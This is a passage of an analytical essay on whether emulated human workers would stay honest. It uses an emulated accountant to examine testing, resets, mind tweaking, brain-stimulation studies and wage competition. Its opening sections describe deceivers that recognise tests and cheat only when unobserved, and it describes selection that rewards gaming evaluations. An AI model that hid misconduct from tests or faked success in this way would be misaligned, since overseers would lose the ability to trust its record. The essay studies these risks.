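A firm that tests many versions of a worker and keeps those that pass is selecting for the ability to pass. Suppose it trains the accountant in 1,000 different ways, producing 100 versions that are thoroughly honest, 890 that give in to one temptation in a hundred, and 10 deceivers that recognise every test and cheat only when they are not being tested. After 1,000 tests, all 890 will almost certainly have failed at least once. The 100 honest versions and the 10 deceivers will have passed every test, so the deceivers' share of the remaining versions will have risen from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

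The firm then copies one version a million times. If it picks that version at random from those that passed, there is a one in eleven chance that all its workers will be deceivers. If it picks the most productive version, and deceivers get some of their output by cutting corners, the chance is higher.

Emma's developers take a greater risk. Whenever she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They stop when she makes no more bad choices in the tests, which could mean that she has become honest or better at recognising tests. They could hold back some situations for a final check, but if she failed it and they adjusted her again, they would need new situations for the next check.

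Mind reading might expose the deceivers. *AGI and Lock-in* treats it as a warning sign if an AI system is trying to work out whether it is in a test. This conflicts with Hanson's safeguard, which would keep emulations in line by having them all suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens. Honest accountants would then wonder about it too, so the warning sign would no longer single out the dishonest ones.

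### Restarting before character drifts

Tests apply to the saved version of the accountant, but work changes people. *AGI and Lock-in* lists ageing, physical deprivation, social pressure and new arguments among the things that alter human values. An accountant could easily meet both social pressure and new arguments at a client's office where everyone shifts a few sales into December and the finance director argues persuasively for it. Restarting the accountant from the saved state undoes these changes.

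For short tasks, restarting may have no downside. Shulman points out that human productivity varies greatly with fatigue, boredom and distraction. A firm could save an emulation at its best and start every job from that moment, which might multiply output severalfold on tasks under an hour. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does many bureaucratic jobs best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

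Restarts make longer work less efficient because each one erases what the copy has learned. Suppose an accountant needs 20 hours to get to know a client's books. If the accountant is restarted after every 40-hour week, it spends half its working time relearning them. Restarting it once in a 2,000-hour year reduces that to 1 per cent, but over the year the client could persuade it to be dishonest.

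Shulman's solution is to save a new state once the copy has learned what it needs, and to restart from that. But nobody has tested the new state, which has spent 20 hours with the client. Testing the original took little work per accountant because one set of tests covered a million of them. If each client's accountant needs a separate saved state, 1,000 one-hour tests would add half a year's work for each. Fifty tests would add only 2.5 per cent of a year's work, but even if the copy passed them all, its violation rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, many firms would probably run only fifty tests or none.

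*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that workers can't do their jobs competently if they are constantly reset. It suggests letting some workers accumulate experience while others, closer to the tested state, check their work. A fresh copy of an accountant could notice a January invoice in the December accounts without knowing the client's whole history, but it would be more likely than an experienced one to miss a fraud recognizable only from that history.

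Restarting also erases experience that would make the accountant harder to fool. A human accountant who discovers that a client has lied will check that client's figures more carefully the next year. A copy restarted every morning trusts the client as much as it did on the first day, so the client can tell it the same lie again.

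## Altering a mind to strengthen or remove its attachment to rules

A firm whose emulated accountant fails its tests could scan somebody else or alter the accountant. A technician can change the properties of any cell or connection in the file that holds an emulated brain, run the result, and restore the saved state if the change does harm. The effect on honesty depends on how separate a person's attachment to rules is from their skills. If the two rely on mostly the same cells and connections, a firm could not weaken one without damaging the other, and its workers would keep roughly the scruples of the people it scanned. If they are separate, a firm could sell versions of the same accountant with stronger or weaker consciences.

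### How much of a mind a firm could change

Hanson expects only "a limited set of tweaks" to work. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the raw machine instructions without the programmer's names and comments. In a tangled program, a change in one place can cause faults almost anywhere.

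His opponent in the exchange, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains are modular, citing brain implants with a few hundred electrodes that can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that one example does not make brains more modular than most software. Some people also lead fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half the brain, but it is easier for a brain to survive damage than to be improved.

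Hanson thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely. He considers it more likely that some inclinations will weaken, such as those for art, sex and parenting. He expects features to last longest if they support social interaction, embody shared standards or exist in most mammals. Norm-following seems to fit that description, but the willingness to follow norms could still weaken because it is closer to an inclination than a capacity. An emulated accountant could hardly work without knowing what company law requires, but might come to care less whether the accounts comply. In *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, Garvey (2018) questions the common view among evolutionary psychologists that moral psychology has stayed unchanged since the Stone Age, which gives some further reason to doubt that it is so durable.

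Shulman proposes altering emulations by trial and error, which would not require understanding the brain. A firm would make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, alter each copy's software to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and test them all. Shulman expects most of the copies to come out impaired or mentally ill. The firm would delete those and build its next generation from the few that did better. Some changes would help only copies of the person they were discovered on, while others would also work on unrelated emulations.

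Suppose that one random change in a million makes the accountant more scrupulous without spoiling the work, and that an hour of testing exposes nearly all the failures. Finding that change takes about a million hours, or one hour for each of the million accountants who will have it. The search would then be worthwhile even if Hanson were right about almost every individual change. But if the improvement needs two changes at once, each useless alone and each one in a million, the search takes a trillion hours, or 500 working years per accountant. Shulman's method therefore depends on whether a mind can be improved in single small steps, and nobody knows whether a human brain can.

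A search also selects only for traits the firm measures. An hour-long test can show whether a copy can reconcile a ledger, but not how honest it is. A firm looking for faster accountants would probably keep some changes that also weakened their scruples, and Shulman expects competition to push firms to accept such risks.

### Changing compliance with an electric current

The nearest thing to a tweak in living people is transcranial direct current stimulation, in which electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain. Researchers believe anodal stimulation makes the neurons under the electrode easier to excite and cathodal stimulation makes them harder to excite. For comparison, some participants get a sham treatment that feels the same. Much of the work on norms targets the right lateral prefrontal cortex, behind the right side of the forehead.

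In *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) gave 63 people money and asked how much they would share with an anonymous partner, who in some rounds could punish a stingy offer. Applying a weak anodal current to the brain made people share more when they faced punishment and less when they did not. A cathodal current had the opposite effect in both situations. The stimulation did not change what people thought the norm required or how much punishment they expected (Bownds, 2013, *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation*). It probably did more than change how cautious they were with money, because the effects were much weaker when the partner was a computer (Live Science, *Zapping the Brain Makes People Obey Social Norms*).

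If a firm gave its accountant the equivalent of anodal stimulation, it might get more honest accounts when an audit was likely and less honest ones when an audit was unlikely. If the firm tested the change only under audit, it would see only the improvement.

Voluntary and fearful compliance may depend partly on different brain regions. Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018), in *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, sorted people into those who are fair voluntarily, those who are fair only to avoid sanctions, and those who are reliably unfair. The voluntary group had higher resting activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a region that helps people understand other minds. People who were fair only under threat differed from the unfair group in a prefrontal area involved in self-control. These are correlations, but if they reflect causes, a firm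 that wanted voluntary honesty might do better to alter the temporo-parietal junction than the prefrontal cortex.

Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2017) tested honesty more directly. They had 145 people roll dice and report the results, with money at stake and no way for anyone to check. Anodal stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the same general area, greatly reduced cheating without changing people's moral beliefs, impulsiveness or willingness to take risks. PsyPost's *non invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the region "regulates the trade-off between honesty and personal material gain".

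In a follow-up experiment with 156 people, stimulation made no difference when the lie earned money for someone else. An accountant who moves January's sales into December usually does it for a client or an employer, so the treatment might have no effect on a very common kind of accounting fraud. Stimulation also didn't change the people who cheated at every opportunity, and a firm would most want to change those people.

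The dice result is hard to reconcile with the sharing game. Anodal stimulation made the dice players more honest even though nobody could punish them, but it made Ruff and colleagues' volunteers less generous when they faced no punishment. Perhaps telling the truth and sharing money depend on different processes.

Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, tried to separate rule-following from kindness. They asked 103 people to drag balls into a blue or an orange box, and each choice won or lost a few cents for the player, a stranger or both. People chose freely in one part of the experiment and had an arbitrary rule in the other, such as always using the blue box. Following the rule sometimes cost money. People who follow even such arbitrary rules also tend to cooperate more in other experiments.

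About a third of the participants followed the rule whatever it cost. In the trials that affected only one person's money, the rest followed it 98 per cent of the time when it paid and 44 per cent when it did not. They followed costly rules 52 per cent of the time under cathodal stimulation and 32 per cent under anodal stimulation. The stimulation did not change their free choices in these trials, so they could still see which option paid best.

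People followed the costly rules less often when the region was made more excitable, the opposite of what we would expect if its job were to restrain selfish impulses. Gross and colleagues conclude that the region weighs the costs and benefits of a rule against a person's own goals, so quietening it makes people follow rules more blindly. People under cathodal stimulation also followed more of the costly rules that took money from the stranger, which looks more like docility than honesty. An accountant altered in this way might follow the tax code scrupulously but also book a false invoice if the manager made that the rule.

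The evidence for this is weak. Results differed between the two kinds of stimulation, but neither differed clearly from sham stimulation, and the comparison leaves out the 36 people who always obeyed.

Later experiments have varied the task instead of repeating it exactly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Altered Voluntary Cooperative Norms Compliance*, again changed voluntary compliance, this time among players with equal power. It is still unclear whether stimulation also changes what people believe is right. *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward*, which used magnetic pulses, found no change in what people rated as fair or appropriate. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that stimulation changed people's beliefs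 about the norm in a game where players contribute to a common fund.

These methods are also crude. Gross and colleagues ran electrodes measuring 5 by 7 centimetres for 30 minutes. A technician working on an emulation could permanently alter one type of cell in one region, so the human results are a poor guide to how strong a tweak could be. They are more useful as a warning that a change that raises compliance in one situation can lower it in another.

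### Injuries that spare the intellect

Brain injuries are cruder still, but their effects last. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain lesion. The patients had no damaged region in common, but every lesion site was functionally connected to the same network. That network includes regions involved in moral judgement, valuing outcomes and understanding other minds, but not those responsible for cognitive control. A further 23 cases, in which the link between lesion and crime was less certain, gave the same result.

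A firm that wanted to remove an accountant's conscience might therefore be able to do so by damaging any of many places in the brain. The study does not show how reliably this would work, because Darby and colleagues chose patients who had already committed crimes, and most people with brain lesions never do.

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults with prefrontal damage from before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence, and both lied, stole and showed little remorse. People who suffer similar injuries as adults can usually still explain what they ought to do, even when they fail to do it. These two could not, which suggests that they had never learned the rules properly. An emulation of an adult accountant, if altered after scanning, would probably resemble the patients injured as adults, keeping the knowledge of the rules that makes it employable but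 losing some of the motive to follow them.

Anderson's two patients had normal intelligence, but they planned badly, handled money badly and depended on others for support. A human employer would soon have dismissed them. The same defects would matter less in a short-lived copy, which might spend an hour checking invoices and would never have to plan for next year.

### A built-in reward for approval

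Steven Byrnes, who studies human motives as a possible guide to designing safe AI, has proposed a mechanism that could explain the attachment to rules. He treats the brain as a learning system with built-in rewards, which make pain bad and food good. One of these rewards, he argues, comes from other people's feelings about us. We get a small reward when someone who matters to us seems pleased with us, and a small punishment when they seem displeased. Byrnes calls this "approval reward" and suspects that it originates in a few groups of cells in and around the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain.

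Imagining approval also brings some of the reward. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. This could explain why people follow rules in private. An accountant who is alone with the books and thinks of moving an invoice will also picture, at least faintly, a respected colleague's reaction and find it unpleasant. Byrnes is confident that this feeling persists in the short term even when someone is certain that nobody will find out, but is less confident that it lasts.

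On this account, weakening the reward would remove the discomfort but leave the accountant's skill and most other drives intact. Byrnes explains some sociopaths this way: their bodies react weakly to other people, which weakens all the social rewards but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. An accountant altered like this would still know how colleagues would react to a fraud, but would treat their reaction as just another fact to consider when planning.

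Strengthening the reward would have mixed results, because the same reward also drives people to claim credit, dodge blame, flatter the powerful and play down bad news. It attaches people to the rules of those they admire, whatever those rules are. A firm that wanted law-abiding accountants would have to control whom they admired as well as how strongly they felt the reward.

The hypothesis is speculative, since nobody has identified the cells. Critics object that approval reward is so loosely defined that it could explain almost any behaviour, and that wanting approval does not explain why anybody started punishing rule-breakers. Byrnes replies that people first got angry with those who made their lives worse, and that others then learned to read such anger as a sign of what a person values, so displaying it could win approval. Emulation would make the theory much easier to test, because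 researchers could silence the suspected cells in one copy and compare it with an unaltered one.

A firm might also weaken the trait by accident while trying to improve concentration. *How Human Are Meditators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when the mind wanders. It quotes a finding that people were lost in thought 46.9 per cent of the time, which gives an employer a reason to reduce the network's activity. Hanson suggests that it might be worthwhile to design emulations that spend much less time worrying about their image. But the network is also active when people reason about right and wrong, empathise with others and think about themselves. If Byrnes is right, some of the activity that an engineer would take for daydreaming keeps the accountant honest. Activity in this network also falls when experienced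 meditators meditate, and they are not known for committing fraud, which is a reason not to assume that reducing it would make emulations dishonest.

### What foxes gained besides tameness

Animal breeding offers some evidence of what else changes when breeders select for one disposition. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation he bred only from the small minority least fearful and aggressive towards people. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work, reported in 1999 that 70 to 80 per cent of the foxes now belonged to the tamest class, which sought out human contact. The foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones, and some had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that the tame kits were as good as puppies at following a human's pointing finger, although nobody had bred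 them for it.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) disputed part of this story. The foxes' ancestors came from farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had been selecting animals since the late 19th century. Some of those foxes already had white patches and were friendly to people, so the selection in Siberia may not have caused all the changes attributed to it. Trut and colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from their own. The dispute is mainly about the side effects, and there is little doubt that the Siberian foxes became much tamer.

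The experiment makes it plausible that a firm could breed or tweak minds for an easy temper without losing ability, and might even gain some. Owners may want tameness for its own sake, since it is a form of docility, but a fox that lets anyone pick it up would presumably let a thief do so too. Breeding changes genes that affect the whole animal as it develops, while a tweak changes an adult brain, so the side effects could be quite different.

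### If emulations chose their own motives

Emulations that controlled their own saved states could also alter themselves. Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated a society in which people can choose how much they care about others. In the standard version, 100 simple agents play two-person games. Each agent's satisfaction depends on the weights it gives to its own gain and its partner's:

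satisfaction = a × own gain + b × partner's gain

A prosocial agent gives its own gain and its partner's gain a weight of 0.5 each. If it gains 10 and its partner gains 6, its satisfaction is 8. An altruist, with weights of 0 and 1, would have a satisfaction of 6. In each round every agent plays ten games, then moves its weights towards those of an agent that seems to be doing better. A few weights change at random. The simulation runs for 5,000 rounds.

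If poverty had no consequences, either nearly all the agents ended up wanting good results for both players, or nearly all ended up wanting bad results for both. Sandberg and Fabiano call the agents who want mutual harm sadomasochists. Their society was stable because they enjoyed losing together, however poor they became. When the simulation removed the 5 per cent of agents with the lowest actual gains, the sadomasochistic society almost always collapsed, and only the prosocial society remained stable. With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population was a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents.

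Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic threshold for developed countries is below 5 per cent, and quite possibly below 1 per cent. For emulations on subsistence wages, it could be much higher, because a copy that cannot pay for its hardware stops running. On this model, low wages would protect an emulated society from the strangest motives.

They also considered an agent that thinks ahead before changing its motives. A purely selfish agent among typical humans would do better by its own selfish standards if it cared more about others, because it would then reach more agreements that benefit both sides. A selfish accountant might therefore pay for a tweak that made it kinder. However, the model assumes that agents know one another's preferences. If they did not, a selfish agent would do better to pretend to care about others than to change its motives.

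Results were less reassuring in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. The population switched between mostly cooperating and mostly betraying. Uniform populations could cooperate very reliably, but they were vulnerable to betrayers from outside because they had no subgroups able to resist. A workforce of a million copies of one person might share this weakness, since it would be about as uniform as a population can be.

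The model leaves out memory, reputation, conflict between groups, and law. Two prosocial accountants who want each other and their client to do well could agree on a false tax return, because the tax office is not a player in their game.

### Losing the motives in the copying

An emulated accountant could also lose its scruples through an error in the original emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the activity of single cells throughout a living human brain will probably remain out of reach. Modellers would have to fill the gaps with findings from animals, inferences from cell structure, or machine learning, in which software adjusts the unknown parts of the model until the whole model performs well. The result of machine learning would depend on how the modellers define good performance.

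Modellers can easily score an emulation on whether it can reconcile a ledger, but would struggle to score how much it minds a false entry. Many settings of the unknown parts might produce a competent accountant, and only a few of those would reproduce this particular person's conscience. Unless the modellers also find a way to measure conscience, the software has no basis for choosing those few.

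The danger is greatest if the missing parts govern learning, because the emulation could pass its tests and only later start to differ from the original. This risk would be highest for emulations of young people. Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* reports that the right lateral prefrontal cortex is not fully developed in teenagers. An emulated teenager's brain would have to finish developing under whatever learning rules the modellers had supplied.

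Approval reward, if it exists, would be easy to lose in this way, because it depends on small groups of cells that contribute little to office skills. Rewarding the finished emulation for good behaviour might not replace it. Byrnes argues that if someone presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following rules, the robot will learn to want people to notice it following rules. A firm could check for a loss by presenting the same temptations to the original before the scan and to the emulation afterwards, though the two might behave alike in the tests and differ elsewhere.

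### Why the attachment is easier to weaken than to strengthen

Evidence from humans suggests that an attachment to rules is considerably easier to weaken than to strengthen. Damage to many different parts of the brain can weaken it, whereas the changes that raise compliance in experiments often increase only the fear of punishment or the readiness to follow any rule at all. Removing the attachment completely while keeping every skill may be impossible, since the patients who came closest could not manage their own lives. But a firm would not need to remove it completely. An accountant who minds making a false entry half as much as before might still pass every test of skill, yet give in to twice as many clients who ask for one.

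This imbalance matters even if no firm wants dishonest workers. Suppose a firm has made 50 tweaks to an emulated accountant, all purely for speed. If one tweak in ten slightly weakens the accountant's attachment to rules and one in fifty slightly strengthens it, the accountant ends up with five tweaks that weaken it and one that strengthens it. To keep its workers as honest as the person it scanned, the firm would have to test for honesty after every tweak and reject some that make them faster.

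## What wage competition rewards: honest work or the appearance of it

Scanning, testing and tweaking determine what kinds of accountant exist. How common each kind becomes depends on how often somebody pays for another copy of it. The standard equation of selection, which biologists use for genes and economists for competing business strategies, gives the change from one round of copying to the next:

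share next round = share now × (growth of this type ÷ average growth of all types)

"Share now" is the fraction of accountants who belong to the type. A type's growth is its number of copies at the end of a round divided by its number at the start, so a type that grows by 1 per cent has a growth of 1.01. The average weights each type's growth by its share. Because the equation divides by this average, a type's share rises only if the type grows faster than average, however fast the whole profession is growing.

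Suppose 1 per cent of accountants are rule-benders and they grow 1 per cent faster per round than the rest. Average growth is then 1.0001, and after one round the rule-benders' share has gone from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. Nobody would notice. But the ratio of rule-benders to others rises by 1 per cent every round, and to reach half the profession it has to rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. This takes

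log 99 ÷ log 1.01 ≈ 460 rounds

If the rule-benders grow 10 per cent faster, it takes about 48 rounds. A round is the interval at which employers reconsider whom to copy, and its length in human time depends on how fast the emulations run. In the table, they run at a thousand times human speed.

| Advantage per round | Rounds to go from 1 per cent to half | Human time, weekly rounds | Human time, yearly rounds |
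|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 4,600 | 32 days | 4.6 years |
| 1 per cent | 460 | 3 days | 5½ months |
| 10 per cent | 48 | 8 hours | 18 days |

Among human accountants, 460 yearly rounds would take more than four centuries. Hanson guesses that the era of emulations might last only a year or two of human time, which is still long enough for most of the changes in the table.

If honest accountants had the 1 per cent advantage instead, the same three days would cut the rule-benders from 1 per cent of the profession to about 0.01 per cent. Whether rule-bending helps or hurts an accountant's chances of being copied therefore matters more than the size of the effect.

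### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats the advantage of cheating as fixed, but it probably shrinks as cheating spreads. Banks lend against a company's accounts because most accounts are honest. If false accounts became more common, banks would trust all accounts less, and a false set would be worth less to the client. The share of rule-benders might therefore stop growing at, say, a fifth of the profession.

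The calculation also leaves out luck and the size of orders. A rule-bender that starts as one copy among a million would usually die out by chance before a 1 per cent advantage had any effect. But a firm that ordered a million copies of it at once would skip all 460 rounds.

The equation also assumes that new copies have whatever trait made the old ones successful. A short-lived copy that learns to cut corners will usually end within hours, and the habit ends with it. Corner-cutting spreads only if it was already in the saved state, or if the firm saves a copy that has done well and makes the next ones from it.

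### Selecting for apparent success

Employers who save the copies that did well can judge them only by what they see. Hanson bases his central claim about rule-keeping on this in the chapter *Rules*. He argues that where enforcement is weak, competition selects for honest success but also for cheating that looks like success. He expects more of this among emulations because they would compete harder than people do now.

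A small example shows how strong the effect could be. A firm puts 100 copies of its accountant through different apprenticeships, then saves the one that closes the most files in a trial week. Honest apprentices close 100 files on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Ten of the apprentices have learned to skip some checks, which lets them close 5 more on average. The apprentice with the highest count will be a corner-cutter slightly more than half the time, and the firm will make a million copies of whichever one wins. If corner-cutters instead spread gradually with the same 5 per cent advantage, they would need 45 rounds to go from a tenth of the profession to half.

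Several other changes that Hanson forecasts would increase the reward for looking good. He expects employers to tie more pay to measured performance and make more use of track records. He also expects emulations to behave like people who win and keep power today, who sell themselves harder, flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. An accountant who behaved this way would be less likely to object to the December entry.

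Hanson thinks emulated society would be especially eager to choose laws that stop cheats from prospering. It would have more to gain from such laws. But a firm whose own accountants cheat successfully has a reason to oppose these laws, and humans have not always achieved good enforcement even when they all needed it.

### Clan reputation and loose norms

Hanson also describes incentives for honest work. A clan sells the labour of thousands or millions of copies, so it has a reputation to protect, and it may own part of the firm that employs them. He expects reputation and part-ownership to build trust between clans and firms, and to lead workers to focus on being useful instead of gaming the firm's evaluations.

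Clans have some advantages over individuals in maintaining a reputation. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, a laboratory study of trade between strangers, identifies two methods available only to groups: sharing information and punishing their own members. Copies of one person should find both easy. Reputation can also partly replace the law. Aaron Sojourner and colleagues found in an online labour market that an employer's reputation can act as collateral against opportunism when nobody enforces contracts, though their evidence concerns the honesty of employers, not workers.

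A larger clan is also easier to catch. Suppose the chance that a client discovers a particular false entry within a year is one in 100,000. A human accountant who cheats 20 clients has a 0.02 per cent chance of being discovered. A clan that cheats a million clients has about one chance in 22,000 of escaping discovery. One discovery would also warn every other client, since their accountants have the same character as the one that was caught.

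This protects clients best against a clan that cheats routinely. If the accountant gives in to only one client in a thousand, as in the earlier example, the clan makes 1,000 false entries and still has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the year undetected.

Hanson's forecast about culture points partly the other way. He expects competition to favour "low context" attitudes to rules, where people state rules explicitly so that a stranger can follow them. He also expects a loose attitude to interpreting social norms. He infers both from the direction cultures have moved during the industrial era and from reasons to think these attitudes suit a modern economy.

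Explicit rules should help an emulated accountant know what the law requires, and they make violations easier to prove. But they also make it easier to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The effect of a loose attitude to norms is harder to assess, because it would weaken both the pressure to join in when the whole office shifts sales into December and the pressure to abstain when colleagues disapprove. The forecast is compatible with a workforce that ignores dress norms but files accurate accounts, though it suggests that such a workforce would depend more on written rules and less on shame.

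### When the customer wants the rule broken

The best evidence on how competition affects rule-keeping comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so a garage can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010, and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

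Each extra rival raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so with one more rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the effect of the average one, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

A higher pass rate does not prove cheating, because garages in busy areas might test better cars or do better repairs. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which competition should have no effect if their explanation was right. Rivals did not raise pass rates at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. The most telling evidence comes from comparing cars built up to 2000 with those built from 2001. A mechanic can hide a fault by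 clearing the car's computer, but the computer then shows that some of its checks are incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on the older cars and only one on the newer cars, so this trick is less likely to work on the newer ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to, as 40 per cent closed within a year and another 34 per cent in the second. A newly scanned clan trying to win work from an established one would be in much the same position.

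Customers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. If a strict garage fails 7 per cent of its customers and a lenient one passes them all, the strict garage has about 0.8 per cent fewer returning customers each year than the lenient one. That is close to the 1 per cent advantage in the worked example. At this rate, lenient garages would take about 600 years to grow from 1 per cent of the trade to half of it.

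Selection at that speed cannot explain what happened in New York in four years, so garages evidently changed their behavior in response to the incentive. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new employer, so leniency seems to depend more on the business than on the individual inspector. Selection would also be faster in an emulated economy, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience 600 years in about seven months. Rule-benders could then spread even if no honest accountant started bending the rules.

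An accountant who moves January's sales into December is more like an emissions inspector who passes a polluting car than a seller who cheats a customer. The client wants it done, so an accountant who refuses loses business. The people harmed are outsiders, such as lenders or investors.

### Honesty as something a firm can afford

The garages could compete only on quality of service because the state fixed prices. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) explains how price competition can also make firms less ethical. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct and acts more ethically when richer. When rivals cut their costs by employing children or bribing tax officials, prices fall. The honest owner then earns less and is willing to give up less money to stay honest, even if the owner's values haven't changed.

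One of Shleifer's five examples is earnings manipulation. A firm that inflates its reported profits has a higher share price, so it can raise money cheaply and buy other companies with its shares. An honest rival may be taken over before investors discover the truth. Another example is a bribe that reduces a tax bill. The official and the taxpayer both gain, so neither reports it. The same is true of an accountant and a client who agree on a false entry.

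He argues that moral persuasion works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and can rarely withstand competition where there are none. Emulations on subsistence wages would be an extreme case, because they would have almost no income to give up for honesty. Kaushik Basu's *When Competition Corrupts* reaches a similar result through selection. In his model, corrupt firms have lower costs and drive out honest ones once the market is competitive enough.

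Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to improve conduct in the long run because it makes societies richer. Richer societies spend more on ethical behaviour, both by enforcing laws and by private choice. Their ideas of what is ethical also become more inclusive and cooperative.

This qualification applies poorly to emulated workers. In Hanson's forecast the economy doubles every few weeks, but the number of workers grows with it and the wage stays near subsistence. A copy in the thousandth week would be no more able to give up income for the sake of honesty than a copy in the first. Growth would enrich the owners of hardware, land and shares, including many humans, so any extra willingness to pay for honest accounts would have to come from them.

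Shleifer supports his argument with examples but does not measure the size of the effect. Other economists doubt that it is general. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) model suppliers who judge their acts by the consequences, and find that intense competition does not crowd out this kind of ethics, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations. The garages fit this exception quite well. Facilities with a rival nearby were less likely than isolated ones to be among the strictest tenth (9.1 per cent against 10.9 per cent), while the difference at the lenient end was too small to be sure of. An emulated market might likewise lose its most scrupulous accountants long before it filled up with dishonest ones.

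### A theory in which scruples survive

Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, points out that misconduct has flourished both in markets with many firms and in markets with few. British lenders and brokers mis-sold insurance on loans when there were 6,619 firms in the business, while between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate at the centre of another scandal. He explains this with a model of how firms respond to competition and people respond to temptation.

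If people weigh the consequences of misconduct, the effect of competition depends on how it changes prices. In a mass market, where customers see little difference between suppliers, new rivals force prices down. The expected penalty in the model depends on the profit a firm stands to lose, so it shrinks faster than the gain from misconduct, and misconduct increases. In a niche market, firms respond to new rivals by raising prices for their most loyal customers. They then have more to lose on each sale, so misconduct falls. If a million copies of one accountant competed with a million copies of another, they would clearly be in a mass market.

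If misconduct instead provokes an immediate emotional reaction, it causes the same discomfort however much money is at stake. In a market of many small firms, the profit from any one act is too small to outweigh that discomfort, so people stay honest. Thanassoulis suggests that professional training can replace calculation with this kind of reaction by teaching people to respond to the rule-breaking itself. On this theory, a firm that wants honest accountants on subsistence wages should train them to find a false entry repellent rather than to estimate the harm it does.

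However, the theory takes people's reactions as given. In an emulated market, a competitor could run accountants who lack these reactions and would collect the small profits that others refuse. Each of those profits might be worth only 1 per cent of a fee, but the table above shows the effect of a 1 per cent advantage. The market would stay honest only if such accountants were unavailable or if something else made their cheating unprofitable. Trades with only a few suppliers are even less predictable. Thanassoulis finds that they can end up with either general honesty or widespread misconduct, and Hanson's argument about wages requires only two good clans in a trade.

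### Large firms that behave better under pressure

Evidence from large companies shows the opposite pattern to the garages. Chen, Su and colleagues, in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, studied 8,427 listed American firms between 2000 and 2018. They measured competitive threat by how closely a firm's product description matched the changes its rivals were making to theirs. In the third of cases with the least competitive threat, 17 per cent of firms broke a rule and were penalised for it in a given year, compared with 7.4 per cent in the third with the most.

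Part of that gap arises because firms that break rules tend to be large, and large firms have more factories where violations can occur. The relation remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for size, industry and profitability. Misconduct also fell among firms in industries that had lost much of their protection from imports, but Chen and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition is the cause. Their main data also cover only violations that federal agencies found and penalised, so firms facing more competition might commit just as many violations and hide them better.

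Their explanation is that competition makes misconduct more expensive, because customers, employees and investors who dislike it can go to other firms. Every kind of violation they examined was associated with slower sales growth, and the link was stronger in competitive markets. Employees were also more likely to leave after violations that harmed them. The most common offence in the data was a breach of workplace safety, which injures people the firm needs to keep. In New York, by contrast, the people who could go elsewhere wanted the rule broken.

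### What competition does to people in an hour

Laboratory experiments test whether competition changes how people behave, separately from its effect on which firms survive. Earlier results were contradictory, so for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design an experiment on the question and ran 45 of the designs on 18,123 people. In one, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. Half of them could also win 70 pence by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen rival.

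On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, so a typical person under competition behaved about as well as someone at roughly the 47th percentile of the group without it. Results also varied between designs more than chance would explain. Competition clearly or probably improved behaviour in one or two of them, and Huber and colleagues estimate that another such experiment could plausibly show anything from a substantial harm (−0.48) to a moderate benefit (+0.31). The half of the designs that other teams rated as better showed no clear effect.

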